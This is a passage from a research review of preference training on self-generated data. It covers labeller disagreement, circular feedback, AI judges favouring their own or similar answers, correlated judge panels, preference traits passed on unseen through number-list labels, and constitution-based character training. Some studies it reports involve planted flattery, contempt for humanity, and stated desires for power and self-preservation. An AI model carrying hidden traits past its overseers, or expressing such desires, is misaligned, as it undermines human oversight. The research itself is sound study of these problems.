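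The researchers added this material to a much larger training set for a version of Gemma 3 4B. Three senior experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written which answer. The model trained to imitate the expert answers won 51.3% of the judgments against the same model trained without them, and lost 14.4%. This is a large effect given that the expert answers made up only about one in a thousand of the training examples at that stage.

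Adding the preference pairs had much less effect. The model trained on both won 28.0% of the judgments against the model trained only on the answers and lost 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the chosen answers were already in the imitation data, so the pairs mainly added the rejected answers. The pairs made up less than 3% of the preference data. Because the chosen answers mostly came from people and the rejected ones from models, the model could have learned to recognise human writing instead of the framework.

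Sencar and colleagues did not compare the trained model with the experts, so the results don't show whether it exceeded its designers. They also did not test the obvious, easier alternative of putting the framework in a prompt and having the model write both answers. That comparison would show how much of the experts' year of work a prompt could replace. The experts' work probably matters most on questions where the model misunderstands the framework, because a prompt would then produce confident mistakes.

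### Why human labels are an imperfect yardstick

The experts in this study often disagreed about which answer was better, even though they had developed the framework together. Their kappa was 0.142, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the comparison between the two expert-trained models, it was 0.036. All three experts preferred those models to the original overall, but one expert's choice on a given pair was a poor predictor of another's.

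By contrast, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, but filtering accounts for part of this. For each pair, they kept the three judgments that agreed most, then removed the pair if those three still differed widely. They also used a version of kappa that counts small differences in strength of preference as near agreement. Filtering makes the training data cleaner but hides how often people disagree.

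Jin and colleagues measured agreement without such filtering. Three doctoral students and six language models judged the same 300 pairs. On average, two students agreed on about 78% of pairs, a student and a model on 83%, and two models on 93%. One student agreed more often with each of the six models than with either of the other students.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often the students and the models were right. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each student's mistakes are independent of the other students' and the models'. Students who agree on 78% of pairs are then right about 88% of the time. To agree with those students on 83% of pairs, a model must be right about 94% of the time, so the models would be more accurate than the students. But models that accurate would agree with each other on only 88% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. They agreed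 on 93%, which suggests they share many of their mistakes.

The estimate ignores ties, which the students could also choose, and it would count a mistake as correct if people and models both made it. All three students worked in computer science, but the questions covered hundreds of subjects, so they were poorly placed to check some of the answers. They could easily have missed a confidently stated error about pharmacology, for example.

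People and models can both favour longer answers, so they are likely to share some mistakes. When Sencar and colleagues' experts compared the original model with the ones trained on expert material, which wrote more than twice as much, longer answers won more often. Some of this preference was deliberate, because the experts wanted answers to give context and explain disagreements, which takes more words.

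Model rankings based on human votes can also change after adjustment for length and formatting. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people compared an existing Nvidia model with models that AI systems had trained. The Nvidia model was rated 1,134, and a model trained by the AI system Astra was rated 1,041. After the adjustment, the Nvidia model's rating was 1,054 and the Astra-trained model's was 1,061, which put the Astra-trained model slightly ahead.

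Reward models can learn a preference for long answers from human labels. One of Wang and colleagues' reward models rated a short correct answer higher than a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. For another, trained on labels for questions in languages other than English, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet the chatbot trained with the first reward model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests with an AI judge, while the chatbot trained with the second scored 69.8. Either the first model's labels taught something more useful, or the AI judge also favoured long answers.

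In some datasets, length is not a major problem. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined about 170,000 of Anthropic's human-labelled pairs and found that the chosen answers were on average less than 2% longer than the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues took their 2,000 test pairs from the same collection.

However, these labels are hard to predict. The best of ten reward models agreed with 72% of them, which makes the 64.4% that Yang and colleagues reported for helpfulness look better. Adding simple measurements such as length and toxicity raised the highest agreement to 83%, so label noise explains only part of the difficulty.

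In many of the labelled pairs, both answers are also bad. In one pair, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The chosen answer suggests tricking a gullible person into handing over a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop. A model that preferred the rejected answer would be marked wrong, although it might only have ranked theft as worse than a disgusting prank.

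### Telling error from improvement

One way to find out whether a model is better than its human labellers is to look at the pairs on which they disagree. Someone with better information decides each of these pairs without knowing which choice came from the model. If every pair has one correct choice, the model's lead in accuracy is

(share of pairs in dispute) × (share of those the model gets right − share the person gets right)

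Suppose a designer and a model disagree on 20% of pairs, and the model is right about 60% of those. The model is then 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 4 percentage points, more accurate than the designer. With 200 disputed pairs, the model would rarely be right that often by chance. The agreement rate alone can't show which of them is more accurate, because it would still be 80% if the model were wrong in 60% of the disputes. None of the comparisons described here checked who was right on disputed pairs in self-generated data.

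Running a program or consulting a reliable source could settle a question about code or facts. In a specialised field, an expert with enough time to check the answer could settle it. Someone who is no better informed than the original labeller can't, and neither can another AI judge that shares the model's mistakes.

Judgements of tone and style can rarely be checked against an outside authority, but developers can ask the same people to judge again with more time. If the labellers move towards the model's choice, their original labels were probably hasty. They should also rejudge some pairs on which they had agreed with the model, to show how often people change their minds anyway. Showing them the model's argument would spoil the test, because it could persuade them even if it were wrong. Comparing answers of similar length would show whether the model had simply learned to prefer longer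 ones.

Some disagreements reflect different tastes rather than errors. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was given some of each buyer's choices between descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right only 61.6% of the time, and did better than chance for 79% of buyers. A stronger model would probably do better, but two buyers can want different things from the same description. No label is then correct for everyone, though a model can still predict one person's choices better than another person could.

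## Circular feedback and the model's own blind spots

A human label can correct a model's mistake because the person often doesn't share it. Self-generated data lack this protection because the same model interprets the prompt, writes the answers and, in some methods, judges them. A blind spot is an error the model makes at every step, so its own data can't reveal it. In experiments with repeated training, some traits faded, some persisted and some grew. Adding other models as judges helped less than their number would suggest, and an answer key helped more than further rounds of self-judging.

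### What circular feedback means

Feedback is circular with respect to an assumption if the training data would be exactly the same whether the assumption was right or wrong. Suppose a model treats a confident tone as part of being helpful. It sounds more confident when a prompt asks for a helpful answer than when a prompt asks for an unhelpful one, and when it compares two answers, it tends to prefer the more confident one. Given the same prompts, it would write the same pairs and attach the same labels whether or not confident answers really served users better. The designer therefore can't tell from the pairs whether the assumption is right, and collecting more of them won't help.

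We can write the model's estimate of the quality of an answer y as q(y) + b(y), where q is the true quality and b is the model's error. Every step of the process depends only on this sum, so the data would be the same if part of b were really part of q.

The definition applies to one mistake at a time. A model can mistake confidence for helpfulness and still recognise abuse well, so training it to be less abusive may work. Labelling by prompt avoids the mistakes a model makes when it compares finished answers, but the model still has to interpret the prompt.

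Outside information can break the circular feedback only if it would differ depending on whether the model's judgment is right. If a model favors confident answers, for example, checking their facts could show that many are wrong, which checking their spelling could not.

### One mistake over several rounds

To see how a blind spot develops, suppose the model is wrong on half of a set of obscure questions, whether it sounds confident or hesitant. It sounds confident in 60% of its answers with no added prompt, 80% with the positive prompt and 40% with the negative prompt. A confident answer is twice as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one, while a hesitant answer is only a third as likely. By the ideal formula with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by six, so the trained model sounds confident 90% of the time. Confidently wrong answers rise from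 30% of all answers to 45%, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

The model rates this as an improvement. Suppose it picks the confident answer in 70% of pairs that differ in tone, and picks at random in the rest. It will pick the trained model's answer over the original's in 56% of comparisons, and over the prompted model's in 52%. A designer who relied on these comparisons would conclude that training worked better than prompting.

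The next table shows what happens if the process continues, assuming that the prompts keep changing the odds by the same factors.

| Share of confident answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompts produce equally many confident answers | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The prompts differ, and each round continues from the latest model | 60% | 90% | 98% | 99.7% |
| The prompts differ, and each round restarts from the original model | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

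The error persists if both prompts share it equally and grows if they don't. Restarting from the original model limits the growth but doesn't reverse it. A self-judging model can produce similar growth even when both answers come from the same prompt. With the 70% preference above, the share of confident answers would rise from 60% to 78%, then 89%, then 95%.

Errors that vary randomly from pair to pair can average out, so whether self-training helps depends on how many of a model's errors are consistent.

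### Do judges favour their own answers?

The best-known sign of circularity is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found self-preference in all of them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own caption a perfect score, while most of the other judges scored that caption below their averages.

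A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this from self-preference. On questions that a judge had answered wrongly and another model correctly, they measured how much probability the judge gave to its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with a third model's wrong answer and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

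Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder varied widely between models. On the 50 questions from the MMLU knowledge test that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, it gave its own answers a probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B instead favored other models' wrong answers, giving them 31% and its own 19%. Asking the judges to reason before voting had mixed effects and increased the Qwen models' self-preference.

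The main problem with self-generated data is that models are poor at recognising their own mistakes. The uncorrected 62% matters more here than the 19-point difference, because a wrong label does the same damage whether the judge favoured its own answer or couldn't tell that the answer was wrong. Favouritism also matters less than usual, since the same model wrote both answers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. It measures similarity roughly as

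κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the real figure is 91%, κ is one half. The full version of κ also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine language models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the results were adjusted for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

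Similarity also limits what a student model can learn. The same paper trained three larger models on labels from four smaller ones across fifteen tasks. The students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. A model that supervises itself is as similar to its supervisor as possible. Sharpening can still make it more reliable, but it has no second source of knowledge to learn from.

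### How much a panel of judges adds

An obvious reply to the charge of circularity is to let a second model judge the answers, or a whole panel. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent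 ones.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges would have reached 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member.

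Because human opinion defined the correct answer, some of these shared errors may be defensible readings that most people reject. For a designer who wants a model to follow human judgement, they are still errors, and the panel can't catch them.

Other panels had similar problems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. This panel still beat each of its members, so combining correlated judges can be useful.

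The correlations in *SynthAVE* averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the formula, a second judge from the same family adds about a third as much as an independent judge would, and one from another family adds about half as much. A designer who can add only one judge therefore gains more by using another developer's model than by writing a new prompt for the same model.

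The benefit may decline as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but Davidson and colleagues also found overlapping errors in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both gave more than 90% of the stock-market figures correctly in one test, yet they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

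Even if two models are wrong on the same questions twice as often as chance predicts, the second can still correct many of the first's mistakes. If each were wrong on 10% of questions, both would be wrong on 2%, so each would correctly answer 80% of the questions the other got wrong. A second model removes much of the circularity on factual questions like these, but much less on the subtler language judgements in Kohli's study.

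### A preference passed on through numbers

A judge can also add a bias of its own that nobody could find by reading the answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, showed this with lists of numbers. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, received a few numbers and continued the list in five different ways. The judge was another copy of the same model. One system prompt told it that it loved cats, and another was neutral. For each continuation c, the researchers calculated

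log P(c | cat prompt) − log P(c | neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. The score is the same kind of log-ratio that determines what a model learns from opposite prompts. The researchers then trained the student with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs and asked it, in many different wordings, to pick its favourite animal from a list.

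The student's measured preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control model, and fell by 7.9 points when the researchers reversed the labels. For lions, the changes were +9.5 and −3.7, but for pandas they were only +0.3 and −1.1, so the effect is not reliable. The student had written all the numbers before anyone mentioned an animal, so the preference could only have come from the judge's selection.

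The judge picked the best and worst of five continuations, which can happen in 20 ways, so each pair's label can carry up to 4.3 bits of information, rather than the single bit the paper describes. This is still very little, but it adds up over thousands of pairs.

In a second round, the trained students wrote new numbers, the judge scored them, and training continued. When the researchers trained the student to imitate the chosen numbers, the difference between normal and reversed labels grew for all three animals, including from 2.3 to 3.7 points for lions. With DPO, it shrank for all three, including from 13.2 to 9.6 points for lions and from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats. The paper's general claim that such traits strengthen over repeated rounds therefore holds only for imitation.

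The effect also depended on access to the judge's probabilities. When the judge instead compared two number lists and named the one it preferred, students trained on its choices did not develop the expected preference. For cats, normal labels did not produce a stronger preference than reversed labels on any test question. A judge trained to have a preference passed it on for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

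An ordinary AI judge that answers in words thus passes on hidden traits only weakly, at least in this small model. Labelling by prompt may pass them on more strongly, because the prompted model writes the answers itself. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model with the animal preference wrote the numbers and a second model imitated them. This raised the second model's preference for cats by 6.5 points, lions by 1.4 and pandas by 4.6. If a positive prompt gives the model an unintended tendency, filtering the answers for visible signs of it may not remove it.

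### When self-judging stops helping

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues popularised self-rewarding, a method in which a model answers questions, grades its own answers, trains on the resulting preference pairs and repeats the process. They hoped the model would become a better judge as well as a better writer, so that each round would produce better labels than the last. Later work has tested the limits of this process.

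*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the model has to work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so the researchers could compare the model's own labels with an answer key. Gemma 3 4B wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. In the first round, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable, and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. The researchers then trained the model with DPO. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles up to eight.

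| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own labels | 40.7% |
| Two rounds with its own labels | 43.3% |
| Three rounds with its own labels | 44.1% |
| One round with the answer key | 46.6% |
| One round with its own labels, then one with the answer key | 53.2% |
| Two rounds with its own labels, then one with the answer key | 52.6% |

The first round helped a lot, but the gains then nearly stopped. The figures for the second and third rounds are the best of four settings. In the third round, the other three settings gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, which is worse than the model they started from. A single round with correct labels beat three rounds of self-judging, and added another 12.5 points when it followed a self-judged round.

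The self-judged rounds seem to have made the model more reliable at puzzles it could already sometimes solve, while the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed. Sharpening would produce this pattern, which also fits Fu and colleagues' convergence theorem. The theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident in its own top answer, but not that the answer is right.

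Gemma 3 12B came much closer to the score achieved with the answer key when it revised its solutions using its own feedback. Training on pairs that contrasted a solution it had judged wrong with a revision it had judged right raised its score from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with the answer key. The 1B model gained nothing from the same procedure and often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. A capable model may therefore make few consistent errors on a task like this one, where it can check each step by logic.

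Qi and colleagues also trained the 4B model on a wider range of reasoning questions, some without automatically checkable answers. Its score rose by 1.6 points on a set of mathematics problems and by 2.9 on word problems with tables, but fell by 0.2 on grade-school arithmetic. They suspect the model could not tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one. They didn't isolate the cause, and the training questions also differed from the test questions.

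For these puzzles, a designer who can write a solver provides better labels than the model does. The results don't rule out that a model could provide better labels than a designer who finds the puzzles hard.

### Traits that fade, persist or grow

Accuracy can stop improving while other traits continue to change. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted seven traits in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. Each model then wrote training data for the next one. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as growing if its score rose by at least 15 points by the fourth round or later.

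In most experiments, a fresh copy of the initial model learned to imitate the previous model's answers, and traits usually persisted or faded. With enough data, a mystical and effusive tone lasted for twenty rounds without getting stronger. Traits rarely grew, and small changes to a run could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that started from 24 examples, but fell almost to zero in a run that started from 26. When the researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times with different random seeds, the trait never grew again. In a variant that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

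Preference training increased optimism and mystical language much more reliably. In each round, the latest model wrote the chosen answers, the initial model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the latest model. This imitates a company that keeps updating a chatbot for users who always prefer its newest version. Both traits grew from round to round and became extreme in some runs. The answers mostly stayed coherent, but their sentences became shorter and more repetitive.

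When every round restarted from the initial model, most of this growth disappeared. But the ideal formula predicts almost as much growth with restarts as without them. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the difference between the latest model and the initial one by ten per round when training restarts and by eleven when it continues. The real runs probably stopped long before reaching the ideal solution, so restarting kept many small steps from adding up. If so, much longer training could cause growth even with restarts. This explanation fits the one setting in which a trait grew despite restarts, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate.

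According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's existing biases if the model learns from examples in a roughly Bayesian way. This is compatible with the finding that imitation rarely strengthens a trait, because Roe and colleagues planted their traits in models that didn't originally have them, and each new copy began without the trait. Under the theorem, a planted trait could fade as the original habits return. A blind spot from pre-training is one of those original habits, so it may be harder to remove than a planted trait.

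### Loss of variety

Repeated self-training can also narrow what a model produces. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses a definition of model collapse from earlier work: the progressive drift from the original data when each model learns from the output of its predecessors. Previous studies found that the text became less varied in vocabulary, sentence structure and content.

Sampling alone can make a model lose a rare kind of answer. If a model gives that kind of answer 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not including it. A model that perfectly imitates a sample without it will never give it, so later rounds can't bring it back.

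Preference training adds a second cause, because it is designed to shift probability towards high-scoring answers. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) applied it for four rounds to teach models to store new information in their weights. In one version, the number of distinct outputs in a sample of 100 fell from 82 after the second round to 5 after the fourth. Accuracy rose slightly over the same rounds, from 35.4% to 36.5%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change. In another version, distinct outputs fell from 95 to 7 and accuracy fell from 36.6% to 27.6%.

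The next round of training needs pairs of answers that differ. Once nearly all of a model's answers are the same, even a perfect judge has no better answer to choose. Opposite prompts can force some contrast, but more and more of that contrast then comes from the prompts themselves.

### Checking the model against itself

Designers can try to find blind spots without outside help by asking the model the same thing in several ways. Qi and colleagues tested a simple version by requiring more of the repeated verdicts to agree. This made the labels more accurate but did little to improve the trained model. The 4B model reached 38.4% with a bare majority and between 39.6% and 40.7% with stricter thresholds. For the 12B model, a threshold of 60% gave 51.1%, while 80% gave 47.5%, no better than before training. A strict threshold discards many pairs, and the rest can still include mistakes that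 the model makes every time.

Looking for contradictions is more promising. Davidson and colleagues imagine two friends who disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game and ask GPT 5.4 to check both versions. On such games, the model accepts a correct score 80% of the time and rejects an incorrect one 88% of the time. If the two verdicts are independent, it would accept only the correct score in 70% of cases. It would accept both scores in about 10% of cases and neither in about 18%, and both of these outcomes reveal a mistake without anyone looking up the score. It would accept only the wrong score in just 2.4% of cases.

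If a designer discarded the contradictory cases, 97% of the remaining labels would be correct, whereas asking the model for the score directly gives the right answer half the time. But the calculation assumes that one of the two candidates is right, and a model that has to write its own candidates may never produce the right one. The verdicts may not be independent either. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to accept a false chart position for a song if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

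In the same study, higher reasoning effort did not noticeably improve the models' overall ability to verify facts, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

### Bringing in people and the world

Fresh human data can stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes where people don't share them. Roe and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing real data with synthetic data prevented model collapse. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the majority of labels in an AI-judged dataset became correct only after humans labeled a fifth of the pairs.

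Kohli describes a theorem by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that limits how much human labelling a model can save in evaluation. If a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This applies to a model that judges its own answers, so a designer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels to measure whether training has helped will still need at least 500, however many self-judgements are available.

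Automatic checks can supply correct labels without a person judging each pair. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) had models write small programs that simulate causes and effects, such as how a drug affects a protein and how that protein affects a tumour. Running the program answers questions like how large the tumour would have been with the drug. A model improved its causal reasoning by training on simulators it had written itself.

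Here the computer works out the consequences correctly even when the model can't, so the model's mistakes in that step don't enter the feedback. But the computer doesn't check whether the simulator is realistic. If the model wrongly made the drug shrink every tumour, each answer would follow correctly from that false assumption. Astorga and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using meaningless variables, which have no real-world behaviour to get wrong.

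Most qualities that designers ask for have no such program, but parts of them can often be measured. In the example of the confident model, 200 factual questions with known answers would be enough to reveal the problem. The number of answers that were both confident and wrong would rise from about 60 before training to about 90 after one round. Accuracy would stay at 50%, so the designer would have to think of measuring tone and accuracy together.

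## How far the wording of the specification sets the result

Designers control the prompt more directly than any other part of the process. In experiments that changed the written specification, the wording clearly affected which qualities a model learned. It had much less effect on how the model interpreted those qualities in situations the text didn't mention, because the model had to rely on its own understanding there. A model can therefore behave better than its prompt specifies, but it can also pick up habits that nobody asked for.

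### Describing good behaviour and pointing to it

A specification can describe good behaviour through rules, such as "don't give instructions for making weapons", or through sample answers. Its author then has to know what good behaviour is in each case. A specification can also refer to a standard that its author can't fully state. One of the sixteen principles in Constitutional AI was for the judge to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The person who wrote that principle didn't need to know what someone wise would say to, for example, a man whose business partner is stealing from him.

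People often use a description to pick out someone they haven't identified, such as "the tallest person in the room." A tape measure can settle who is tallest, but a model in training has no similar test for wisdom. It has only a concept of a wise person, learned from text in which people gave advice and judged the advice of others. If that concept is better than the designer's, the trained model can surpass both the text and the designer. But if the model associates wisdom with proverbs and vague reassurance, it will learn to produce those.

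Rules and general standards fail in different situations. Suppose a set of rules covers 70% of conversations, and a model that follows them behaves well in 98% of those. In the rest, it reverts to its earlier behavior, which is good 60% of the time, so it behaves well in 87% of all conversations. A model that follows a general standard might behave well in 90% of conversations, whether or not a rule covers them. It does better overall, but eight points worse where a rule applies. Using the rules where they apply and the standard elsewhere would give 96%, provided the model could tell whether a rule applied.

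### One general principle against many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested this trade-off with an AI judge. They wanted to discourage five traits in a chatbot's answers, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. One constitution had four principles for each trait. The other had nine sentences about what is good for humanity, such as a question about which answer indicates "less of an overall threat to humanity".

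In their cleanest comparison, the researchers had a judge with 175 billion parameters label the same pairs of answers under each constitution, then trained a reward model on each set of labels, so that only the principles differed. They then gave the reward models about a thousand questions on each of nine traits. One question was whether the assistant would say it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals.

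For some traits, the general constitution worked almost as well as the specific one. It did poorly on insistence on a self-identity, where the reward models preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, so a designer who cared about that trait would have to name it in the constitution. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity.

None of the general constitution's nine sentences mentions insults or crime, yet a reward model trained with it on a broader set of questions was better than one trained on human feedback at picking the less harmful of two answers. The test used 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers had agreed. This is good evidence that a model can go beyond what the prompt says. It is weaker evidence that a model can do better than human labels, because the reward model trained on human feedback had also learned to value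 helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

Besides the nine sentences, the judge saw worked examples of the labelling task, which presumably carried some information about what the researchers wanted. The choice of questions also affected the result. With the same general constitution, the reward model trained on the broader questions was consistently better at recognising harm than the one trained on questions about the five traits.

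Kundu and colleagues report that the general constitution seemed to work only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters. The judge was that size in every run, so the result shows that smaller reward models couldn't learn subtle traits from a large judge's labels. It doesn't show whether a smaller judge could understand "good for humanity". The specific principles produced a similar jump between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

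The researchers also trained a chatbot on the general constitution and human helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers found it about as helpful as one trained on the original Constitutional AI principles, and nearly as harmless. It expressed less desire for power and survival, but the wording may not be the reason, because its reward model was trained on questions about such traits and the other chatbot's on attempts to provoke harmful answers. Without the helpfulness labels, the general-constitution chatbot became evasive after about 250 training steps.

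Training on the general constitution also made the chatbots stop expressing opinions. When the researchers asked one whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country", it replied that AI systems should leave such issues to people. None of the constitution's nine sentences requires political neutrality. Some designers would want neutrality and others would object to it, and the text gives no way to decide between them.

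The model has to interpret the principle, which Kundu and colleagues call "a potentially huge problem." They expect its interpretation to be "culture-bound" and to vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before developers release the system.

### What smaller changes in wording do

Later work looked at how to phrase a constitution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tried to make models cautious about gambles. Unlike wisdom, this quality has an exact definition, so the researchers could check each choice against a formula with constant absolute risk aversion, in which an amount x has the value

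u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

If x is in dollars, a 50% chance of winning $200 is worth about the same as a guaranteed $57 under this formula, compared with $100 for someone indifferent to risk.

Rewriting procedures as statements improved the results on all four models, especially Gemma-4-31B. For example, "compare the possible losses before choosing" might become "I am cautious with large sums". But the amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution, and Gemma models took on the character much more readily than Qwen models. So a designer who tests two phrasings on one model can't assume that the better one will also be better on another.

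It is also easy to credit the specification with behaviour the model already had. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the model partly followed the rules about honesty and avoiding harm before any training, which made the effect of training on those rules harder to see. For this reason, the paper's constitutions also include a rule that the model should prefer six cheeses more common in America to six European ones.

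### Ten sentences about a character

*Open Character Training* shows how much a short description can change a model. Maiya and colleagues wrote eleven constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements. The characters included sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful assistants, and a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity first. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on each constitution.

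In the first stage, another model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers with the constitution in its prompt, and the model in training wrote the rejected answers without it. The data were therefore not strictly self-generated. Training used DPO, with an added term that rewarded imitation of the chosen answers. Some questions came from a general collection, and others were written to suit each character.

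In the second stage, the trained model answered ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it to imitate these 12,000 texts, hoping to fill in details of the character that the constitution had left out.

To test how well the trained model kept its character, they had the original model write the first answer in a conversation, then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". A classifier predicted the character from the second answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, and the share of comparisons in which an AI judge rated the fully trained model more coherent.

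| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognised after the first stage | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Character recognised after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than the prompted model | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than after the first stage | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The trained Llama and Qwen models clearly beat their prompted versions on coherence, while Gemma's result is close to a tie. But GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

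The improvement between the stages is more relevant to self-generated data, because the model wrote all the text used in the second stage. After training on this text, the model's character was more stable and its answers were more coherent. But the second stage also added a lot of training, and Maiya and colleagues did not compare it with the same amount of extra training on other text.

Maiya and colleagues also measured which of about 150 traits each model preferred to express. Training on a constitution strengthened the traits it described and suppressed opposite traits it never mentioned. They conclude that the models learned the constitution's general intent as well as its specific wording. DPO may be a simpler explanation for part of the suppression, since it makes a model less likely to write as it did in the rejected answers.

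The three models' trait rankings also became more alike after training on the loving constitution, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87. The constitution could have caused this, but so could GLM 4.5 Air, because all three models learned to imitate its interpretation of the constitution.

The models mostly kept their general abilities, but Qwen did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, after training on the flourishing constitution. Its score fell from 54.7 to 47.9, with standard errors of about 1.2, so it became more likely to choose falsehoods on this test even though the constitution describes a character who tells hard truths. Gemma's score barely changed. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses only for the harmful character, but Qwen's drop seems notable too.

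### The same model with and without a constitution

*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* describes an experiment that needed only one model. GPT-4.1 wrote the chosen answers with the flourishing constitution, which has fifteen statements, in its prompt, and the rejected answers without a constitution. The researcher then used DPO to train GPT-4.1 on 350 examples, which was enough to change its manner noticeably.

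The untrained GPT-4.1 tends to answer political questions with lists of pros and cons, but the trained model called the death penalty "deeply flawed and unjust". The constitution doesn't mention capital punishment, so that view came from the model.

This is almost the opposite of the 2023 result, in which the chatbots trained on the good of humanity declined to give opinions. The flourishing constitution has similar sentences about humanity, because Maiya and colleagues based it on the 2023 principle. It also has a statement against "middle" views, which could explain the difference, but the models and the training differed too. A designer could not have predicted either result from the sentences about humanity alone.

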